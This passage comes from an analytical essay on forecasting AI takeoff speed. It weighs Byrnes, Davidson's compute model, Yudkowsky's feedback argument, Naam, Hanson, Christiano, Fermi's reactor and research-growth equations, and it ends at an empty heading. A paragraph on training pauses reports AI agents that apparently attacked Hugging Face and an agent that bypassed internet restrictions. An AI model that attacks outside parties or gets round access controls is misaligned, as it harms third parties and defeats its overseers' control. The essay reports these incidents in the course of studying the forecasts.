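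Byrnes expects training to be cheap too, and to take perhaps a couple of weeks. If the AI had to go through 20 years of experience at the brain's rate of computation, finishing in two weeks would take about 520 cards working in parallel, which a small company could afford.

These assumptions lead almost directly to a very sharp takeoff. Existing chips could run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. Byrnes guesses that researchers would need between 0 and 30 person-years of work to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence, while the scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes large language models, allows for millions of person-years. He estimates that this would take two years or less, and doesn't rule out that it could happen in a single training run. His argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, though he thinks it could shorten the takeoff further.

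Suppose instead that the first human-level AI is a large model that needs a lot of computing power to run as well as to train, so that it takes up most of the available hardware from the start. Its owners can't multiply it a millionfold by renting more machines, because those machines don't exist. They have to build more of them or make the model more efficient, and both take time. Large models don't guarantee a slow takeoff, however. Byrnes notes that *AI 2027* also predicts radical change within months, because it assumes that a huge and growing amount of AI labour will speed up research enough to overcome the difficulty of each improvement. Byrnes expects a similar speed because he assumes that little research remains to be done.

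A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* disputes that the small design would come first, arguing that people will get any algorithm working at massive scale before they get it working with little computing power. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, the commenter argues, somebody would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automated large parts of AI research.

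Byrnes's general reply to arguments for a gradual takeoff is that it would require a bottleneck that allowed impressive results but prevented superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't see what that bottleneck would be. This isn't very strong evidence, because it's hard to list the bottlenecks of an algorithm that nobody has discovered. But the commenter's estimate of a year is also a guess about an unknown algorithm.

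Other commenters on *Foom and Doom 1* debate whether the simple algorithm exists. One observes that several alternatives to the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, perform about as well but not much better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another replies that these alternatives may share a limitation because they all belong to the same general approach. Experiments within that approach can't settle which commenter is right.

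Byrnes and his critics would probably agree that a human-level AI would take off quickly if anyone could train it on a few hundred gaming cards. They disagree about whether we will get that kind of AI. Their forecasts conflict because they make opposite assumptions about the design, and neither side can yet show the other a design. On this dispute, those who doubt that takeoff speed can be predicted in advance look largely right.

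### A probability distribution in place of a design

Someone who doesn't know how much computation human-level AI will need can still say how likely various amounts are. Davidson's report on takeoff speeds, which he wrote in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, is the most detailed attempt to make a forecast in this way. Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation in a training run with the quality of the algorithms:

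effective compute = software quality × operations per dollar × dollars spent.

If 2025 algorithms get ten times as much out of each operation as 2020 algorithms, one operation in 2025 counts as ten operations in 2020.

He then asks how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than one that can perform 20% of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He acknowledges that the evidence is thin. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more increases of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which gives a factor of about 90,000. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest a factor of only about 100. If the hardest tasks require training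 on problems that take a month and the easier ones only on problems that take a few seconds, the factor would exceed 100,000.

Davidson estimates that effective compute would grow about threefold a year if people alone did the research and kept increasing their spending. At that rate, closing a 10,000-fold gap would take about eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gives 12 years, which falls to about five when AI does a growing share of the research. When he runs the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, the median is about three years.

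He used his own judgment to adjust the results for things the simulation leaves out, including sudden breakthroughs and delays in putting AI to use. Both sets of figures are the number of years AI takes to go from 20% of tasks to all of them, which is his measure of takeoff speed.

| Chance of a shorter takeoff | Simulation | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
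| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

He gave rough probabilities of 10% to a takeoff of under three months, 25% to one of under a year, 50% to under three years and 80% to under ten years. He said these probabilities were not robust, especially the first. His measure leaves out the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, which he studied less closely. His best guess was that this step would take under a year.

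Davidson's probabilities depend heavily on the computing requirement. His median estimate was that training human-level AI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ operations, when the largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴. With a median of 10³¹ instead, his chance of a takeoff in under a year rises from 25% to about 40%, and his chance of one in under ten years rises from 80% to about 90%. One reason is that a lower total leaves less room for a wide gap. The other is a kind of hardware overhang. If human-level AI needs less computing, companies will still be using only a small fraction of the world's chips for their largest training runs when the takeoff starts, so they can cross much of the gap by using more chips.

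Davidson's forecast is informative even though the AI's design is unknown, but it assumes that human-level AI will come from improving and scaling up the existing approach to machine learning. It therefore excludes algorithms from a new approach, such as the one Byrnes has in mind. Earlier forecasts based on computing power also have a mixed record. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, on which Davidson built, estimated the computation needed to train a brain and gave a median of 2050.

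### What reviewers objected to

One reviewer, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, thought the work was close to the best anyone could do with this kind of analysis, but compared it to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The most serious objections were that the gap should run from the tasks easiest for AI to the hardest, so AI's improvement within one task, such as the game of Go, is weak evidence of its size, and that several of Davidson's estimates were lower limits. If one line of evidence implies a factor of at least 100 and another implies at least 10,000, the sensible conclusion is at least 10,000, not something in between. A larger gap would make takeoff slower than Davidson thought.

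Another objection points the other way, and it bears directly on whether designs matter. In Davidson's formula, better software multiplies the value of every operation by the same amount, however large the training run. The reviewer cites experiments in which transformers gained more from extra computation than an older architecture called the LSTM. The advantage grew with scale, roughly as computation to the power 0.18. Going from a training run of 10²⁴ operations to one of 10³⁶ would therefore increase it by a factor of

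(10¹²)^0.18 ≈ 150.

A forecaster who measured the benefit of transformers on the smaller run would be wrong by a factor of 150 on the larger one. Several such changes could together produce an error factor in the millions. The 150 figure deserves little weight, because it comes from comparing only two architectures and extrapolating over twelve orders of magnitude. Still, it is a concrete example of how not knowing future designs could spoil this type of forecast.

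The reviewer also wanted Davidson to include the tradeoff between using computing power to train AI and using it to run AI, since the results were very sensitive to it, and to test the simulation by starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with what happened over the next ten years. The reviewer saw a good chance that some algorithmic trick would make takeoff much faster than Davidson predicted, but thought that takeoff might be slower than predicted if something like his model applied. Another reviewer, Kannegieter, gave five arguments for longer median timelines.

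*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later paper Davidson worked on, addresses the narrower question of how fast AI would progress from software improvements alone once it can fully automate AI research. It gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of progress, at recent rates, would fit into less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. These figures don't replace the earlier ones, because they start at a later point and leave out hardware growth, which would probably continue and add to the speed.

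### Who supplies the computation

Davidson also had to guess how fast the supply of computation would grow. He expected world spending on it to double about every three years once people recognised what AI was worth. He based this on the growth of the chip industry, the time it takes to build a factory, and how quickly countries have expanded munitions production in wartime. Spending has recently grown faster. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to invest 77% more than the year before. At that rate, spending would double in about 15 months. But this investment also covers land and buildings, and when buyers compete for the output of the same few factories, some of the extra money goes into higher prices.

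Memory speed also limits how much useful computation a chip can do. Cannell, whom Byrnes quotes, calculated that a leading chip of about 2022 could do up to 10¹⁵ simple operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes a second from memory. A program therefore has to do around a thousand operations on each byte it fetches to keep the whole chip busy. The same data centre can do very different amounts of useful computation for different AI designs, and its advertised speed is an upper limit.

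The chips also need electricity. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, a September 2026 ranking by the research group Epoch AI, puts Colossus 2 first among data centers in operation, at about 946 megawatts. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, that could power roughly 630,000 chips. To double its hardware on that site, an AI would need another 946 megawatts, and greater intelligence would not let it build a power station in a few days.

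People also decide how much of the existing hardware to use. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks after finding that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that, after another incident in September, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models and stop running them with access to tools. The chips were still available, and nobody could have deduced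 these pauses from the models' architecture.

How much difference a pause makes depends on the AI's design. When only a few companies have clusters large enough to train the leading models, a decision by one or two of them can delay the next generation. Byrnes accepts that people could slow down even the takeoff he expects, since in principle one person could do the training very slowly with an abacus. But he thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train the kind of AI he has in mind, so a deliberate slowdown would only work if one group were far ahead and kept its algorithm secret. Even then, he expects the slowdown to gain months at best.

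## Arguments that claim to predict speed without a design

Yudkowsky's case for a hard takeoff starts from the idea that an AI that does AI research can use its improvements to make further improvements. The argument doesn't require an estimate of how much computing power the first human-level AI will use. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls the crucial quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning the extra thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it already has to get better algorithms, faster processors or more hardware.

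Say that each unit of improvement enables the AI to find *k* more units in the next round. If *k* is 0.5, one unit leads to half a unit, then a quarter, and so on, and the whole series adds up to two units. For any *k* below 1, the total is

1/(1 − *k*),

so an AI with a *k* of 0.9 gets ten units altogether and then more or less stops. If *k* is 1.5, each round is bigger than the last, and the twentieth after the first yields more than 3,000 units. Improvement keeps a steady pace only if *k* is very close to 1. When Yudkowsky argued in *Hard Takeoff* that an AI would either peter out or explode, he was in effect claiming that *k* is unlikely to land there and stay there.

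The world economy looks like a counterexample, since it has grown roughly exponentially for a long time. Yudkowsky replies that farming, science and computers made people more productive, but people could never use those gains to make their own neurons faster, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computer chips every 18 months. If the researchers themselves run on those chips, the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that four and a half, and the speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that figure, but he does believe chips would improve faster than they do now. Kurzweil once responded to a similar point from him by suggesting that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the researchers got better, so the old trend would continue. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match.

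Yudkowsky's main evidence for large returns comes from human evolution. If better brains became exponentially harder to produce, the later stages should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*. He also argues from brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour keeping the saving, and brains would shrink as they became more efficient. Instead, they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He infers that better mental algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable.

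This is reasonable evidence against sharply diminishing returns below the human level. For progress above that level, Yudkowsky relies partly on psychology. He argues that human minds are far from the best possible design, noting that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He also knows of no reason for the difficulty to jump just after AI matches people. But the evolutionary evidence doesn't give a speed, because natural selection took millions of years, and he accepts that the difficulty for engineers almost certainly follows a different curve. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study them. One of his own historical examples even suggests diminishing returns. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet he suspects that scientific progress per year has hardly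 increased. He attributes this to large groups diluting each researcher's contribution, a problem AI might avoid, but he also mentions the explanation that later discoveries are harder, which would affect AI too.

### How narrow is the narrow range?

Whether the range of *k* near 1 is narrow depends on how long each round takes. A takeoff could be called comfortable if the pace of improvement keeps growing but takes at least a year to double. If a round takes one day, *k* has to lie between 1 and about 1.0019, because 1.0019 multiplied by itself 365 times is roughly 2. If a round takes a year, *k* can lie anywhere between 1 and 2, a range about 500 times as wide. Someone who considers every *k* from 0 to 3 equally likely should put the chance of a comfortable takeoff at about one in 1,600 with one-day rounds and one in three with one-year rounds.

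So the range is narrow only for someone who already expects short rounds, and the sceptics say nobody can know how long a round will be. A commenter under *Hard Takeoff* similarly objects that the growth constant in Yudkowsky's equation can take any value, and that the equation has no dividing line between fast and slow.

The value of *k* doesn't have to stay constant either. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, where each modest gain in skill takes many times more computing power. If intelligence rises at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then over a time *T* it grows roughly like *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line. Such an AI would keep improving without exploding, and this wouldn't depend on any constant having an exact value. Ord describes another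 class of curves, which grow faster than exponentially but don't reach infinity in a finite time. Yudkowsky might be able to show that such curves are unlikely for AI, but he would need evidence about AI research, because feedback alone doesn't rule them out.

A footnote in Yudkowsky's paper contains what may be a better argument for speed. Some AI designs might need centuries to reach superintelligence, but developers would keep trying others, and the first design that improved quickly would overtake the slow ones. If each new design had an independent 10% chance of a fast takeoff, the chance that at least one of ten designs took off fast would be 65%. This argument doesn't depend on knowing what the designs are. But it works only if the slow designs are very slow, because an AI that took five years to become superintelligent might transform the world before anyone found a faster one. Developers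 also copy each other, so ten designs may amount to only two or three independent attempts.

### Proportionality and recalcitrance

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the feedback argument a more exact premise in a 2010 paper on the singularity. His "proportionality thesis", in a later wording that Yudkowsky quotes, is that within a certain class of systems, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Suppose people can build an AI 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that AI can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and the 49th AI in the series is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first. If each gain is instead half as large as the one before, no AI in the series is more than about 21% more intelligent than those people.

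The thesis therefore matters a great deal to whether an intelligence explosion happens, but it doesn't give the speed, because it doesn't involve time. The 49 rounds would take seven weeks at one a day, or 49 years at one a year.

Bostrom's formula does include time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he writes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as

optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that people or the system itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. Suppose doubling a system's intelligence takes 1,000 researcher-years. A thousand researchers would need a year, while copies of the system that could do the work of a million researchers would need less than nine hours. But if the next doubling takes a thousand times as much effort, the copies will need a year.

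The formula is true almost by definition, so it can't predict anything without values for its two quantities. One of them, recalcitrance, is how hard it will be to improve a machine that nobody has built, which is the same unknown the sceptics point to. Bostrom gives reasons why it might be low. For example, a single missing insight might be all that keeps a system below human level, though whether that is so depends on the system.

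Yudkowsky anticipated this complaint in an imaginary dialogue. One speaker says that "difficulty" is a made-up quantity, whereas anybody can count the transistors on a chip. The other asks us to imagine researchers who think a million times faster than people, so that they do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. They presumably wouldn't still take 18 months to produce the next generation of chips, even though nobody has measured the difficulty. This is a good answer to someone who would extend the old trend unchanged, but it gives only the direction of the change. The researchers might need an afternoon, or they might need a year if they had to wait for factories and experiments, and the dialogue gives no way to tell which.

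### The argument from computational complexity

The novelist Ramez Naam used equally general reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion in two guest posts for the writer Charlie Stross, which had appeared by February 2014. Naam pointed out that computing power per dollar had grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet simulating molecules was still hard, because even with the fastest methods the work rises with the square of the problem's size. If designing minds is like this, he argued, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

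The 70% follows from assuming that a mind of intelligence *N* takes *N*² units of effort to design. An AI that supplies two units can then design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is roughly 70% of 2. But by the same rule, a team that supplies one unit can design only a mind of intelligence 1. Naam assumes that the team designed one of intelligence 2, which would have taken four units. An AI twice as capable, working for the same time, would supply eight units and could design a successor of intelligence √8, or about 2.83, which is 41% more than its own. Later gains get smaller, and the series approaches 4.

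Naam's second post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, does assume that a mind of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. A reader had tried various levels of difficulty in a spreadsheet, and Naam reported that intelligence levelled off in almost every case where difficulty rose faster than intelligence. His conclusion that there would be no runaway therefore doesn't depend on the 70% figure, though it does depend on holding computation fixed.

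Gwern disputes that assumption in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. An AI that can get more hardware or take more time can go past the limit in the spreadsheet. Gwern also argues that an intelligence explosion doesn't have to continue forever to matter, as long as it ends well above the human level. A fourfold advantage over a whole research team, as in the series above, would surely be well above that level.

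Small advantages can also have large effects. Chess programs get steeply diminishing returns from computing power, yet Gwern calculates that Komodo, a leading program of 2016, would have an expected score of 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Gwern also points out that programs do well on some problems that are very hard in the worst case. They have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million cities whose length is within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

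Gwern is right that steep scaling doesn't by itself cap an AI's useful advantage, but it could still slow a takeoff. Under Naam's square law, each doubling of intelligence takes four times as much work as the last. The AI also works twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes twice as long unless the hardware doubles too. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If the hardware doubles every round, ten doublings take ten months and make the AI about 1,000 times as intelligent. If the hardware stays fixed, they take 1,023 months, or about 85 years. The square law therefore allows either a fairly hard takeoff or a very soft one, depending on how fast the hardware grows.

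Nobody has established that the square law is right. Naam himself thought the difficulty might rise with the cube of intelligence, or exponentially. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, disagreed with Naam about how far off the singularity was, but compared the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations from a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

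The discussion of *Why AI may not foom* includes another argument for a limit, which is that nobody can double a program's efficiency more than twice if it is already 25% efficient. This is true, but we don't know how efficient the first human-level AI will be. If it is only 0.1% efficient, its efficiency can still double nearly ten times.

### Hanson's earlier accelerations

Hanson distrusts forecasts that depend on quantities nobody has observed. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he expected the AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as expecting various people to improve various technologies over decades or centuries, with each technology helping people invent the next.

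Hanson preferred an "outside view", which forecasts an event from the record of similar events instead of from its inner workings. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson counts perhaps four occasions when growth suddenly sped up: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From these he predicts that the next transition will take a few years at most, and that the economy will then double in between a week and a month. Yudkowsky gives the current doubling time as roughly 15 years, so growth would be 180 to 780 times as fast. Despite this prediction, Hanson is usually on the "slow" side of these debates because he expects the whole economy to speed up together.

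This is a quantitative forecast that needs no design. But four cases are very few, and it isn't clear that AI belongs with them. Yudkowsky points out that people who take the outside view choose different comparisons. Kurzweil chooses the history of computer chips, while another writer chooses past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which came true. The outside view works well for predicting when you will finish your Christmas shopping, because this year's shopping is much like last year's. It should work less well for an event that differs from all the earlier ones more than they differ from each other.

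Yudkowsky also objected that the AI economy in Hanson's model consisted mainly of copied human minds. He expected faster, larger or better-designed minds to matter much more than extra copies, just as no number of chimpanzees could replace a human researcher. Hanson replied that a modeler can leave out a factor without thinking it negligible. That is fair, but if the missing factors would all speed up growth, his forecast is too slow. Yudkowsky conceded that his own model made only vague qualitative predictions, so he could argue that growth would be faster than Hanson said but not how much faster.

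### Weaker versions first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) relies on a more modest regularity. Before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. Christiano thinks the slightly worse one would already transform the world, affecting growth and military power nearly as much as the better one would. If so, superintelligence will arrive in a world that AI has already changed dramatically.

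In an online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky accepted the first step but rejected the second. He argued that a prototype can contain nearly all the technology of the final version and show almost none of its effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aircraft, but these were not aircraft that flew slightly slower. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to earlier AI technology, yet broke the trend in how well programs played. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of what he called the human brain's "tech", but nowhere near 10% of the human impact on the world. He added that regulation could hide the effects of weaker AIs, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months.

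Christiano had already answered the point about chimpanzees. He argued that natural selection did not favour apes for their ability to build technology, so a small change could suddenly increase that ability a great deal, whereas AI developers select for usefulness and should find useful changes as they go along. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because showing that evolution differs from engineering does not show that engineering will progress smoothly.

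*Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's answer, though its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. It also notes that even the takeoff Christiano expects is much faster than any mainstream view predicts. In the discussion of *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, one contributor agrees that simple changes probably turned apes into humans, and asks whether AI developers would overlook such changes. Thousands of researchers testing small variations on existing systems probably won't overlook many easy improvements. They could more easily miss a change that helps only in a completely different kind of system, such as the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects.

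Christiano's first step doesn't give a duration either, since the slightly worse version might come ten years earlier or an hour earlier. To get a duration, we need to know how much more computation the better version takes. A commenter under *Foom and Doom 1* estimates from AlphaZero, a later Go program, that going from a skilled human level to far beyond the best human might take 30 to 300 times as much. If effective compute grows threefold a year, as in Davidson's estimate for research by people alone, this would take three to five years. But the commenter expects computation to bring smaller gains when AI matches top humans more generally. The same improvement would then take about 38,000 times as much computation, or nearly ten years. All these estimates describe continuous progress, and they differ because they assume different amounts of computation for the same improvement, which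 somebody would have to measure.

### The first nuclear reactor

One example Yudkowsky gave Christiano was the first nuclear reactor. He said a nearly self-sustaining pile of uranium existed before the first self-sustaining one, but only "one hour earlier". Yudkowsky's 2013 paper tells the story at more length and takes the letter *k* from it. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting uranium atoms.

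On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team tested a pile of uranium and graphite in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that the reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. The team held the reaction back with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, then pulled one rod out a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Fermi ordered the rod out another 12 inches and announced that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold before the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

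The value of *k* was only 1.0006. The reaction was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out after a delay, and without them each generation would have been smaller than the last. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it did. Someone who knew *k* but not the delay could not have predicted whether there would be time to push the rod back in. Similarly, predicting the speed of an AI takeoff would require knowing the generation time as well as the returns on self-improvement.

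Fermi's prediction combined theory with measurement. His team had built a series of piles too small to sustain a reaction and used them to work out what *k* would be in a larger one. An early pile at Columbia University in 1941 implied a *k* of about 0.87 even at unlimited size, so the physicists needed better materials. They also kept counting neutrons as the Chicago pile grew.

The reactor example supports the sceptics in one important respect, because Fermi had a design, the materials in hand and a good theory of how they behaved. In 1934 the physicist Leo Szilard could describe a chain reaction in general terms, but nobody had discovered nuclear fission, and he could not have said which element would work or how fast the reaction would go. With only general arguments for an intelligence explosion, we are closer to Szilard's position than to Fermi's. Yudkowsky agrees that we don't understand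 thinking well enough to make predictions like Fermi's, and he offers the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence that AI will behave like uranium.

Fermi made his prediction without a working reactor, using what he learned from piles that could not sustain a reaction. A sceptic who wants to wait for a complete self-improving AI before estimating anything is asking for more evidence than Fermi had.

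The reactor also complicates Yudkowsky's point about prototypes. A pile below the threshold multiplies the neutrons from a steady source by 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Anyone who counted neutrons could therefore see the threshold coming, although the piles' useful power gave no warning. For AI, economic output may be more like useful power, and how much each generation of systems speeds up work on the next may be more like the neutron count. The comparison is imperfect, because a uranium atom behaves the same way in a large pile as in a small one, while a more capable AI may do research in ways its predecessors could not.

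## What growth equations settle and what they leave open

Fermi had an equation for his pile, and his team had measured the numbers that went into it. Economists have a rough equation for how research effort turns into better technology. Since the 1980s, people have applied equations of this kind to AI that does AI research. Using the equation requires only a few numbers, not a blueprint of the AI.

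Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, introduce the idea with a toy example. A company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The ideas in its first two papers halve the computing power a researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next halving takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

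Suppose instead that the second halving takes only three papers. The two researchers then need a month and a half, and if the number of papers required keeps rising by half each time, the next round takes a little over a month. The rounds add up to eight months, after which the company has, in theory, infinitely many researchers. Improvements get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up if each halving takes fewer than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

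### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the usual equation in 1995 to describe technology in general. If *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the amount of research labour, technology improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β).

Here δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, describes how well people work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because they duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β, which is above 0, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then each time technology doubles, the growth rate the same researchers can achieve falls to about 71% of what it was.

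To apply this to AI, let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour one unit of computing power supplies. A company with *C* units of computing power then has

*L* = *CA*

units of AI labour. Putting this into the first equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β).

If the stock of chips stays the same, δ × *C*^λ is a constant, which we can call *k*. The equation becomes

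d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*m*, where *m* = 1 + λ − β.

Better software affects the pace of research in two opposite ways. It supplies more researchers, which adds λ to the growth exponent *m*, and it uses up the easier ideas, which subtracts β. Growth therefore speeds up when *m* is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β.

Many authors use the returns to software research, *r* = λ/β, instead of *m*. When research effort grows steadily, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Because β is positive, *m* > 1 and *r* > 1 both hold exactly when λ > β. The values differ, though. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, *m* is 1.3 and *r* is 2. Ord uses *r* for the exponent called *m* here.

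If *m* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. This is Yudkowsky's narrow range again, and growth would land there only by coincidence unless people aimed for it. But Eth and Davidson say people might keep growth close to exponential by adding restrictions when progress seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow. Governments did something similar during the COVID pandemic, and this kept the number of people each patient infected close to 1 in many countries for long periods.

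### A worked example

Suppose λ is 0.6 and software efficiency is growing at a rate of 1.1 a year when AI takes over the research. At a constant rate, efficiency would triple each year. If *m* is above 1, the model instead reaches a vertical asymptote, where efficiency becomes infinite, after

1/((*m* − 1) × 1.1) years.

The table shows what happens for three values of β, with efficiency starting at 1. The last column shows the case where AI labour makes research ten times as fast from the start.

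| β | *m* | *r* | Efficiency after 1 year | Efficiency after 3 years | Time to asymptote | Time with tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2 | 3.8 | 4.6 million | 3.0 years | 3.6 months |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 55 | 9.1 years | 10.9 months |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 2.8 | 17 | never | never |

After a year, the three cases are hard to tell apart. Someone whose measurements could be off by 20% might not be able to distinguish 2.8-fold growth in efficiency from 3.2-fold growth, but only the second leads to an asymptote. The date of the asymptote is also very sensitive to β. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.55 doubles the wait to 18 years, and raising it to 0.59 extends it to 91 years.

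The initial speed-up divides every length of time in the model by ten, but it doesn't change *m*. When β is 0.7, there is still no asymptote. But efficiency grows nearly 1,700-fold in the first year, which would have taken almost seven years at the old pace. So a takeoff could be very fast without being an intelligence explosion.

With λ at 0.6, making research ten times as fast takes about 46 times as much labour. The company's initial labour depends on how many copies of the AI its chips can run, so the value of the constant *k* depends on the computing requirement that the sceptics question. In the earlier example of a developer whose hardware could run either 80 copies or 1.2 billion, the equation implies that one design would start about 20,000 times as fast as the other. A single value of λ isn't reliable over such a wide range, but the computing requirement clearly matters a great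 deal even when everyone agrees on *m*.

### Estimates of *r*

We can estimate *r* from past research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast cumulative research effort grew. Eth and Davidson gathered estimates from several fields. The most relevant was for image recognition, where the efficiency of algorithms doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI estimated the growth in research effort by counting people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Its median estimate of *r* was 1.4, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8 and 2.4.

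Epoch AI's central estimates of *r* for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for allocating limited resources), 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These are weaker evidence, partly because most of the programs don't use deep learning. Eth and Davidson also roughly estimated an *r* of about 4 for algorithms in general, because the typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year while programming employment and the number of computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. They advise treating this figure with particular caution.

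Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what these data leave out. The figures for deep learning mostly measure the compute needed to train a system to a fixed standard. They don't include the gains from fine-tuning a trained model or giving it better tools, and they don't fully capture new abilities. Eth and Davidson thought that correcting each omission might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and they settled on a range of roughly 1 to 4.

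But all the data come from a period when researchers had ever more computing power for experiments. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips would stay fixed. Allowing for this lowered their estimate to between 0.5 and 2. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at between 30% and 60%, if the stock of chips stayed fixed and people did nothing to slow the process.

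Each doubling of software takes longer than the last if *r* is below 1, and less time if *r* is above 1. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software improves about 30-fold in the first year. If *r* is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the model reaches its asymptote in less than three months. These figures assume that researchers working in parallel don't duplicate each other's work, and allowing for duplication would bring the two cases closer together.

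In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their estimates also fall on both sides of 1, and they warn that the measures of research effort and software progress are very imperfect. For example, counting authors gives a leading researcher and a new student equal weight. If the average researcher became less productive as the field grew, effort grew more slowly than the number of authors, and the true *r* is higher than the estimate.

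Human research may also be a poor guide to AI research. Eth and Davidson expect AI systems to waste less effort when they work in parallel, because copies can share information more easily than people can. But a million copies of one system may keep producing the same ideas. We can measure *r* before the first human-level AI exists, but we have to assume that it won't change much when AI takes over the work.

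### How fast and how far

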